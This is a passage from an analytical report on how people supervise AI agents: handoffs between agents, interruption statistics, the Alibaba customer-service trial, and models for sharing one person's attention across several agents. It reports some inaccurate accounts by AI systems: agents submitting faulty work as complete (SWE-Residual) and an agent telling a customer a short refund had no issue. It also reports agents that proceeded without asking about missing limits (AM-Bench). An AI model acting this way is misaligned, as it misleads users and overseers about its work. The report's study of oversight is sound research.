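The entry for outside actions needs the most care. In an example from *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), one model has selected an invoice, had the user confirm it and paid it, but hasn't yet sent the receipt when another model takes over. If the second model started again, it would pay the invoice twice, and if it marked the job finished, the receipt would go unsent. It needs a record of which choices are fixed, which actions have happened and what remains to be done. The researchers' system lists these before the second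 model proposes its next steps, so the model can't drop an obligation by leaving it out.

### What to recheck when the answer comes

When the accountant replies "leave it out" on Monday, the agent should check a few things before it acts:

1. It looks at the files again. If a colleague added the March file over the weekend, her answer rests on a fact that is no longer true, and the agent should tell her so.
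2. It checks whether her reply, or anything she has written since Friday, changes another requirement.
3. It confirms the real effect of any outside action whose result it never received. *Work Agents* (2026) points out that such an action can finish before the agent has saved the confirmation.
4. It compares the half-finished report with her original request as well as with its own notes.

Agents are bad at finding and fixing faults in unfinished work they take over. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models programming work that an earlier agent had wrongly submitted as complete. On one set of long tasks, their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from the original code. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited changes, ran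 the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. When it had started from the original code, it had passed all 11 of the hidden tests that the inherited code failed.

The researchers used only work with a hidden fault and gave no warning of it, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary resumption fails. They do mean that the agent should check the western totals even when a note reads "western region done". To save time, it can compare file dates first, which takes seconds, and recalculate only what depends on a changed file. A full check against the request is worth the extra minutes before the agent emails the managers.

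The accountant may also have to restart the agent herself after it crashes or is stopped. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), an analysis of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, recommends that software show what it will replay before it offers a "Continue" button. The software should also state separately whether it has restored the conversation, the files or anything outside them. If she had stopped the agent after six of the eleven emails and then restored the conversation to a point before the first one, six managers would have the report, but the agent would have no record of sending it.

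## When do people step in, and does it help?

The accountant can correct or stop her agent at any time, but only if she notices a reason to. Each check interrupts her work on the memo, even when the agent is doing fine. Usage records from 2025 and 2026 show how often people step in and roughly why. They are much weaker evidence on whether stepping in helped, because nobody knows how the same task would have gone if the person had stayed away. A large experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, comes closer to showing whether it helps.

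### How often users interrupt a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code. It counts interruptions per turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

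| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through without approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. A user who has turned off approval prompts can no longer use them to refuse a bad action, so they have to watch the agent and interrupt it.

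That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same numbers. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Their turns may also be longer. If they last 1.8 times as long as a beginner's, 9% per turn for experienced users is the same rate per minute as 5% for beginners. And the two groups may be different kinds of people. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, and may have supervised agents differently from the start.

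The approval figures also come from an older version of Claude Code, which asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Some of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from users finding the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch to the automatic mode on most plans only in August 2026. One reason for the switch was the habit of confirming everything, which OpenAI also warns about and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

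### Why the work stops

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the commonest reasons on each side.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
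| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An interruption doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. In 14% of cases, the user no longer needed the agent or wanted to do the next part by hand. The largest category, at 32%, includes both missing context and corrections. The agent could have asked for some of that context, but some corrections were for mistakes that only a person watching would catch. Breaking down this category would show how many interruptions the agent could have prevented by asking a better question.

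On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect its behaviour.

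The number of stops doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. To judge an agent's question, a researcher would have to know what the agent would have done without the answer. To judge a user's interruptions, the researcher would have to know which mistakes the user let pass. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every serious error or only a few. Agents that ask more often than users interrupt may still ask too rarely, since the models tested in *HiL-Bench* missed more than half of the gaps in software tasks.

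Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The models and the product improved over those months, so the agent probably needed less help. These figures don't show that staff got better results by intervening less.

### How much work agents finish unaided

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that, among the company's research staff, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

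Those hours are an estimate of how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports this correctly, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreads them as the time the agents took. An agent might finish a six-hour task in 40 minutes, so the figure doesn't show how long anybody had to watch before stepping in.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention. The hours again refer to human effort.

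| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The other 65% in the October figure for longer tasks includes tasks that failed, with or without help, so it isn't the share that needed help. The September figure is a share of successful tasks only, so the two figures can't be subtracted from each other. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks, of which 35 succeed unaided, 40 succeed with help and 25 fail. Then 35% of all tasks succeeded unaided, and 40 of the 75 successes, or 53%, involved an intervention.

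How often agents succeed unaided varies widely with the type of work. From August to mid-October, they did so in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate, rather than only gains in ability.

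OpenAI concludes in its September report that agents still need significant steering to succeed. The number of interventions alone isn't enough to show this, because researchers also step in when a task is going well, for instance to add a request, and some of the tasks they steered would have succeeded anyway.

### Can software predict when a person will step in?

If software could tell that a user was about to step in, the agent could ask at that moment and otherwise leave them alone. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues tried this at Carnegie Mellon University in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). Twenty people each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any step. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten.

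People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own tasks. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human actions, about three times what these averages imply. People stepped in to fix mistakes, break the agent out of loops, operate menus it couldn't handle and express preferences they hadn't stated before. For example, some people who wanted toothpaste mentioned the brand only after they saw the agent heading for a different one.

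The researchers grouped the participants by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they gave control back.

| Style | Steps in | When | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent finishes the task |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The person usually keeps control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | The two alternate |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The person hands control back |

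The grouping method, k-means, always produces the number of groups the researchers request, in this case four. With only 20 people, the styles are useful descriptions but not established types.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, leaving out the hands-off group. The counts in this table follow from their published accuracy and F1 scores.

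| Predictor | Steps classified correctly | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 23.9% | 34 | 188 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 |

According to the abstract, training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The gain is large mainly because the starting point was so low. Untrained Gemma raised an alarm at almost every step, and training brought it up to the accuracy of a program that never raises an alarm.

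The trained model is still of some use, since half of its 16 alarms were right. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. When it raised no alarm, the chance that a person would step in was about 12%, only slightly below the 15% over all the steps. An accountant who looked only when it raised an alarm would miss most of the moments when she would have wanted to look.

The model is trained to predict when people intervene, which can differ from when they should. If users tend to overlook a wrong date range, the training data mark that step as needing no help.

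The researchers built the predictor into the web agent so that it prompted people only when the predictor indicated they would step in. Sixteen users rated the result on six questions, such as whether the agent matched their preferences and whether they felt in control. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the original agent. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and the study doesn't compare the two side by side. It also didn't measure task completion. Even if the gain is real, it could come from fewer prompts rather than better timing. Testing a version that issued the same number of prompts at random moments would distinguish these explanations.

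### An experiment with 647 customer-service workers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that answers customers and 345 to carry on without it. The trial ran for 17 days, after two weeks in which everyone worked as usual.

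The agent handled only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. Workers in both groups handled the rest. The worker supervising the agent could watch its chats and take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand a chat to the worker, one when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, and the other when the customer's messages showed frustration or doubt. After any takeover, the worker finished the chat.

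In one example, a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A human worker then took over, found that the customer's request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

Across all standardised requests, workers with the agent had 16.8% shorter chats, but their customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not change reliably. On chats the agent never touched, the same workers were slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. They switched away from those chats less often, apparently because the agent was handling some of their other work.

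To find out when human help worked, Wang and colleagues split the agent's chats by how they had gone. They matched each chat to a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. All effects below are relative to those matched chats.

| What happened | Chats | Duration, as the paper states it | Duration, converted exactly | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
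| Program escalated a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not reliable) | −0.01 (not reliable) |
| Program escalated an upset customer | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points (not reliable) | −0.86 |

(The paper analyses the logarithm of duration and reads the coefficients directly as percentages. That is close enough for small effects but not for large ones.)

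When a chat was escalated for a technical problem, the worker took longer, but the customer was as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. When it was escalated because the customer was upset, the chat took longer still, the rating dropped by nearly a full point, and more customers had to come back. When workers stepped in before either program did, the delay was smallest and repeat contacts may have fallen.

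The customers in the bottom row were no more likely to return, so the agent had apparently solved their problems, and in about half the time. They still gave it much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect the way it communicated was the reason. Low ratings in this experiment therefore don't always mean that somebody should have stepped in to fix something.

### Why late takeovers went badly

The frustration program tended to call in the worker late, after the customer's messages had become more negative. By then the agent had been through about seven rounds with the customer, compared with three or four before the other kinds of takeover. These are very rough estimates based on the average numbers of messages exchanged.

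Workers also put in less effort after these escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and scored lower on seeking information and offering solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats couldn't be saved and so tried less hard. But effort fell by only about a tenth, which seems too little to explain a loss of almost a point by itself. Workers' share of the conversation fell much further, from 65% to 43%, but largely because the agent had already taken up more of it.

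### How much of the difference is selection?

Alibaba randomly assigned the workers, but not the escalation type of each chat. Wang and colleagues matched chats on the customer's history, the worker's record, the type of problem, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. The matched chats were similar on all of these, but a customer's first message may not show that they will be furious by the seventh.

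By definition, the chats in the upset group had gone badly, while the comparison group contained ordinary chats that began the same way. Some of the upset customers would have become upset with a human worker too, so part of the 0.93-point loss would appear even if neither the agent nor the late takeover had done any harm. A fairer comparison would match these customers with others who became equally upset with a human worker and follow both groups from that point.

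The matched estimates for the four types, weighted by the number of chats, average to a fall in ratings of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 in the randomised comparison. Matching evidently didn't distort the overall effect on ratings much. It could still have distorted the differences between types, because sorting unhappy customers into one type makes that type look worse and the others look better without changing the average.

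Workers who stepped in first chose which chats to take over, which could bias their result in either direction. Early intervention works better than the table suggests if they chose unusually difficult chats, and less well if they chose the ones they thought they could save. They earned the same for a chat whether they or the agent finished it, so they had some reason to leave the hopeless ones alone.

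The comparison between stepping in first and waiting for the frustration alarm is also less certain than the paper implies. Judging by the standard errors, the difference in ratings (a loss of 0.52 points versus 0.93) could be due to chance. The difference of about nine points in repeat contacts is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but selection could account for some of it.

Workers' own judgement wasn't clearly better than an alarm, either. Ratings held up best after the technical alarms, which also came early. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that timing matters more than who notices the problem. Alibaba could test this directly by randomly choosing some chats where the frustration alarm goes off at the first annoyed message and leaving it at the usual point in the others.

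The agent dates from May 2024, and a current one would presumably get stuck less often. Customer service also differs from delegated office work because the customer is present and gets angrier while the agent fails. In office work, if an agent uses the wrong quarters in a spreadsheet, the main change over time is that more work gets built on the error.

### When to step in before the agent asks

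The accountant can look at the agent's work now or wait until it asks a question or finishes. As with questions, she should look now if the expected benefit outweighs the effort.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has used the wrong quarters, and that she would spot this if she looked. As before, she loses eight minutes by breaking off from the memo. Catching the mistake at the first quarterly total instead of in the finished draft might save 15 minutes of repairs. That is an expected saving of only 3 minutes, so she should keep writing. Just before the email goes out, the expected saving is the 12 minutes calculated earlier, so she should look then. If she has just finished a section of the memo and would lose only two minutes by looking, the early check is worthwhile too.

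People have the strongest reason to step in when the agent is unlikely to ask. Agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked about limits missing from their instructions, and kept working without them. An accountant who sees her agent open the payroll folder therefore shouldn't assume that it will check with her first. Stepping in also helps when she can give the agent something to act on, such as the right quarters. If she only has a vague sense that the job is taking too long, a status display may be all she needs.

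She has less reason to watch reversible steps closely. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' software appeared irreversible. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and favours making sure they can see what an agent is doing and redirect it. It sells the agents, so it has an interest in fewer approval prompts, but its figures suggest that a person could review the irreversible actions without reviewing everything else. In the sales report task, the action to review is the email to the eleven managers.

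## How should several agents share one person's attention?

The accountant could have one agent working on the sales report, another checking lease dates for her memo, and a third booking the department's lunch. Any of them may need her at any moment, and she can answer only one at a time.

Most people don't run several agents at once yet. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each user had running at the same time in the week before June 11, 2026, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one (67.4% of those with organisational accounts and 63.9% of those with individual ones), and most of the rest ran at most two. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

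These figures are peaks, so someone who ran five agents at once for a minute counts the same as someone who did it all week. Total running time is a better measure of the load. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, they worked for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. OpenAI's staff know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits, so other workplaces may never use agents this much.

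### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers in robotics faced the same question in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress while nobody attends to it. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to get it going again.

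Suppose each of the accountant's agents works for 24 minutes before it needs her, and each question takes eight minutes of her time, as before. Her fan-out is (24 + 8)/8, or four agents. But four agents would take up all her time and leave none for the memo. If she wants to spend half the day on the memo, she can run two.

The formula treats the eight minutes as fixed, although Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood explain why in *Fan-out*. They divide interaction effort into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Checking takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. If each extra agent adds a minute to every question, the accountant needs 11 minutes per question with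 four agents. Her fan-out is then 35/11, or about 3.2, so she can manage only three.

Estimates of fan-out also tend to be too high because people don't leave machines alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run by itself, but the results didn't match what users did. Users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and assigned short tasks when they didn't trust a robot with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can.

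A long neglect time isn't always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it drives more slowly, and that it can be getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end. An agent that never asks about quarters would have a long neglect time but produce the wrong report.

### A model of agents that share one person

Fan-out describes the average load, but not what should happen when two agents need the person at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search the records for that information or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If a search succeeds before the person replies, the agent withdraws the question.

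The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. A central program decides which questions to send, which one the person answers, and what each agent does in the meantime. It tries to minimise the total expected cost, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the records contain the answer | 0.6 |
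| α | Chance that one search finds it, if it is there | 0.5 |
| k | Number of searches that have failed so far | – |
| a | Chance that the person is available in a given period | 0.5 |
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished | 1 |
| c | Cost of one search | 0.1 |
| κ | Cost of notifying the person of a question, even if the agent later withdraws it | Varies |
| η | Cost of the person's time to answer | 1 |

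(In the rule for a single question, p was the chance that the agent's guess was right. Here the agent never guesses.)

Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records at all. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The bottom of the fraction is the chance of k failures in a row, either because the answer isn't there or because the agent kept missing it. The top is the chance that the answer is there and the agent misses it k times, then finds it on the next try.

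Suppose the agent has done all its other work and has sent its question, but the person is away. It should search again only if

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the person the cost of answering, η. It also saves the wait, which averages 1/a periods at a cost of w each. In the example, the total saving is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so the agent compares 3q(k) with the search cost of 0.1.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving | Search again? |
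|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21.4% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 13.6% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent therefore gives up after five failures. The notification cost κ doesn't appear in this condition because the agent has already incurred it.

Before the agent has asked, κ strongly affects when it should ask. With the same values, the agent should ask immediately if κ is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. In an office, κ depends largely on how the software delivers the question. If questions go silently into a list that the accountant checks when she likes, κ is small, and an agent should add its question at once and keep searching. If each question opens a window over her memo, the agent should search first.

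### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with plenty left to do might seem to have less reason to bother anyone. Wang and colleagues prove that it can have more. In their illustration, w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, a is 0.5, and a single search settles whether the records hold the answer, with a 50% chance that they do. The expected total costs work out as follows:

| The agent's situation | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
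|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching first, and half the time it avoids having to ask. For an agent with other work, searching takes a period it could have spent on that work. If it asks first and the person is available, the answer arrives while it works. In the case of the missing sales file, if the accountant's agent still has ten regions to clean, it should ask her about the northern region and get on with the others. If only the northern region remains, it should check the archive first.

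Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%, but lowers the total cost by only 0.05. With these costs, the order changes only when the chance of finding the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. The general effect seems more robust. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings the researchers tried.

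### Letting agents withdraw their questions

Some software makes an agent stop looking once it has asked. In the example with one period of other work, this would raise the total cost of asking first from 3.55 to 4.00, because the agent could only work and wait. Searching first would then be better, at 3.60. If the agent can keep looking and withdraw its question, asking first is better again. The total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the person must answer rises from 50% to 75%.

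The small saving is the difference between larger amounts. Finishing the task three-quarters of a period sooner on average saves 0.75, and less searching by the agent saves 0.05, but notifications add 0.50 and answers add 0.25. If the burden of an answer on the person were 1.2 instead of 1, the advantage would disappear. Estimates of the burden of an interruption vary too much for anyone to be confident of setting η that precisely.

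With repeated searches, withdrawal reduced the cost in every setting tested, by between 1.9% and 6.6% on average, but it raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of those settings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention. That follows from their model, as long as its costs include everything the person loses. If a company counted only the agents' delays, more questions would always look better.

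### Which question should the person answer first?

Software could give each waiting question a priority score based only on facts about its own task, such as its urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone. The person would then answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always best, because the right order can depend on which other agents are waiting.

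Their proof uses three tasks, which could be the accountant's three jobs:

| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales report | 4 | 75% |
| Lease dates | 1 | 10% |
| Lunch booking | 0.5 | 0% |

None of the agents has other work. The accountant is always available, one search settles the matter, and a search costs 0.01. Sending a question costs 0.05, and so does answering it. The total expected cost depends on whom she answers first:

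| Agents waiting | Sales report first | Lease dates first | Lunch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report and lease dates | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| All three | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two agents waiting, she should start with the sales report. While she answers it, the lease agent searches and has a 90% chance of still needing her. If it does, another period's delay and the question would add a loss of 1.1, so the average loss is 0.99. If she starts with the leases, the sales agent has only a 25% chance of still needing her, but the loss would then be 4.1, so the average is 1.025.

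The lunch agent can't find its answer without her. If she answers the sales agent first, the lease agent will probably still need her in the second period, so lunch has to wait until the third. If she answers the lease agent first, the sales agent will probably find its own answer, and she can deal with lunch in the second period. She should therefore answer the lease agent first, although she would start with the sales agent if those two were the only ones.

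Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated thousands of random sets of three tasks and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks clearly should have gone before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of these sets and changed the best overall decision in 0.8%. A simple ranking may therefore be good enough for most people, even though no ranking is always right.

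### Estimating the cost of sharing, two tasks at a time

The software could find the best plan by working through every combination of circumstances, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then combines the results.

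Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of finishing task i if it had a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of finishing tasks i and j with one person between them. The extra cost of sharing is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Suppose two agents can do nothing more until a person answers them. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value for one agent and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average and loses 1 unit in each, so Δ is 2.

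The policy estimates future cost by adding V for each task and Δ for each pair of tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

The researchers tested it on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to compute the optimum for comparison.

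| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each task planned as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

The pairwise policy's cost was 18% lower than that of asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than that of searching once, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

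Almost all of that saving comes from choosing well between searching and asking the person, which software can do for each task separately. Taking account of the other tasks saved only another 1.1% on average. In a separate set of simulations, this added benefit grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, but few people run close to that many agents. An accountant with three agents would gain much more from better decisions about when to search than from a program that coordinates the agents' questions.

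The simple rules do badly in different circumstances. Always asking about the most urgent task was only 6.3% worse than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60.1% worse when they were available a quarter of the time. Searching once before asking was 55.5% worse when the person was always available, because it delayed questions the person could have answered immediately.

### A trial with language-model agents

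Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out the tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. It could extract the suppliers' quotes and calculate their costs in the meantime. A search gave it six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts and outdated versions, and a script played the person. The researchers ran ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings:

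| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Each task planned alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination helped most when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive. Under those conditions, a search wasn't worthwhile for any single agent, so agents whose actions were planned separately never searched and each waited for the person. Under the pairwise policy, they searched 3.6 times per set and asked three questions instead of four, because a successful search also freed the person to answer another agent's question.

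The average saving in that setting was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across only ten sets, so the trial alone can't establish that there is a saving. The model predicted 9.4%, but this close agreement is weak support for it because the researchers drew the person's availability and the search results from the model's own probabilities. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the deadline. The trial shows that a language model can carry out the plan when the documents are clear, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities match those in a real office.

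### What the model leaves out

In the model, an agent never acts on a guess, but the accountant's agent could do so when it drafts the report. Answers and successful searches in the model are also always correct, but a real search may find last year's rule after the company has changed it. An agent that trusted the old rule would withdraw its question, so the accountant would never get the chance to correct the mistake.

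In the model, the person's availability in one period doesn't predict their availability in the next. Real people tend to sit down, deal with several questions and leave again, so the model understates the benefit of grouping questions. Its limit of one answer per period also understates that benefit.

The program also needs values for p, α and a. In tests where it underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, the pairwise policy's average cost rose to 0.74% above the optimum, and the worst case to 10.3%. Planning each task alone did slightly better under that error. These increases are modest, but all the tests used simulated people who behaved as the model assumes.

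Finally, the model uses the same η for every answer. But if the accountant has just answered a question about the sales report, another about the same report should take her less time than one about lunch. Olsen and Wood include this switching time in their account of interaction time, and a program that ignores it will move her between subjects too readily.

### Helping developers keep track of several agents

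In the model, the person is either available or not, and the program always knows which questions are waiting, but real people overlook some of them. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents, most commonly three. The developers most consistently missed requests for clarification and errors. They would return to a window and find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Overlooking questions has the same effect as being available less often. If it reduces *a* from 0.5 to 0.25, the average wait doubles from two periods to four.

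Keeping track of the agents is also hard work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 58% said that tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as that demanding.

Long and colleagues built a tool to help a developer divide their attention among several agents. Before the agents start, it shows which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same file. While they work, it records each session and displays a card for each task. A card turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs the developer, who can then open the agent's window with a click.

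Sixteen developers did one small project with the tool and another with only GitHub's Copilot assistant, in varying order, on a computer the researchers supplied. Each project had six tickets (small programming jobs) and a 20-minute limit.

| | Copilot only | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
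| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort to track the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31, not reliable |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13, not reliable |

Developers completed tickets 63% faster with the tool, but better alerts may explain only part of that. The tool also planned the work, and the study didn't test its parts separately. Six of the eight developers who used the tool first said they still applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, so the comparison may understate the value of planning.

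The study measured speed better than quality. Nobody had to review or merge the code, and the researchers checked only lightly that each ticket had led to a real change. Reviewing the work of three agents could use up much of the time the developers saved.

The tool made it easier to see that an agent needed help, but developers felt no better able to give it. Two of them said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. With the tool, they no longer needed to check, so they knew less when they had to step in. The accountant could have the same problem if a card reads "sales report: needs a decision" and she no longer remembers what she asked for. A card that quotes her original request and shows the affected part of the report would give her more context for the decision.

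### Waits that are too short to use

People often start a second agent while waiting for the first, but the wait may be too short to make this worthwhile. If an agent runs for 75 seconds and the accountant needs a minute to check its work and give the next instruction, her fan-out, the number of agents she can keep busy, is 135/60, or just over two. The time she needs to remember what each agent was doing lowers that number further.

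For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. The participants couldn't predict how long an agent would take. Ten often stayed to watch it, which felt like wasted time, and eleven switched to other work, which sometimes absorbed them for longer than they intended.

A person who leaves an agent running has to keep part of her attention on it while she does something else, because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment. In the laboratory interruptions described earlier, by contrast, the old task stayed paused until the person came back. Each additional agent gives her one more thing to monitor.

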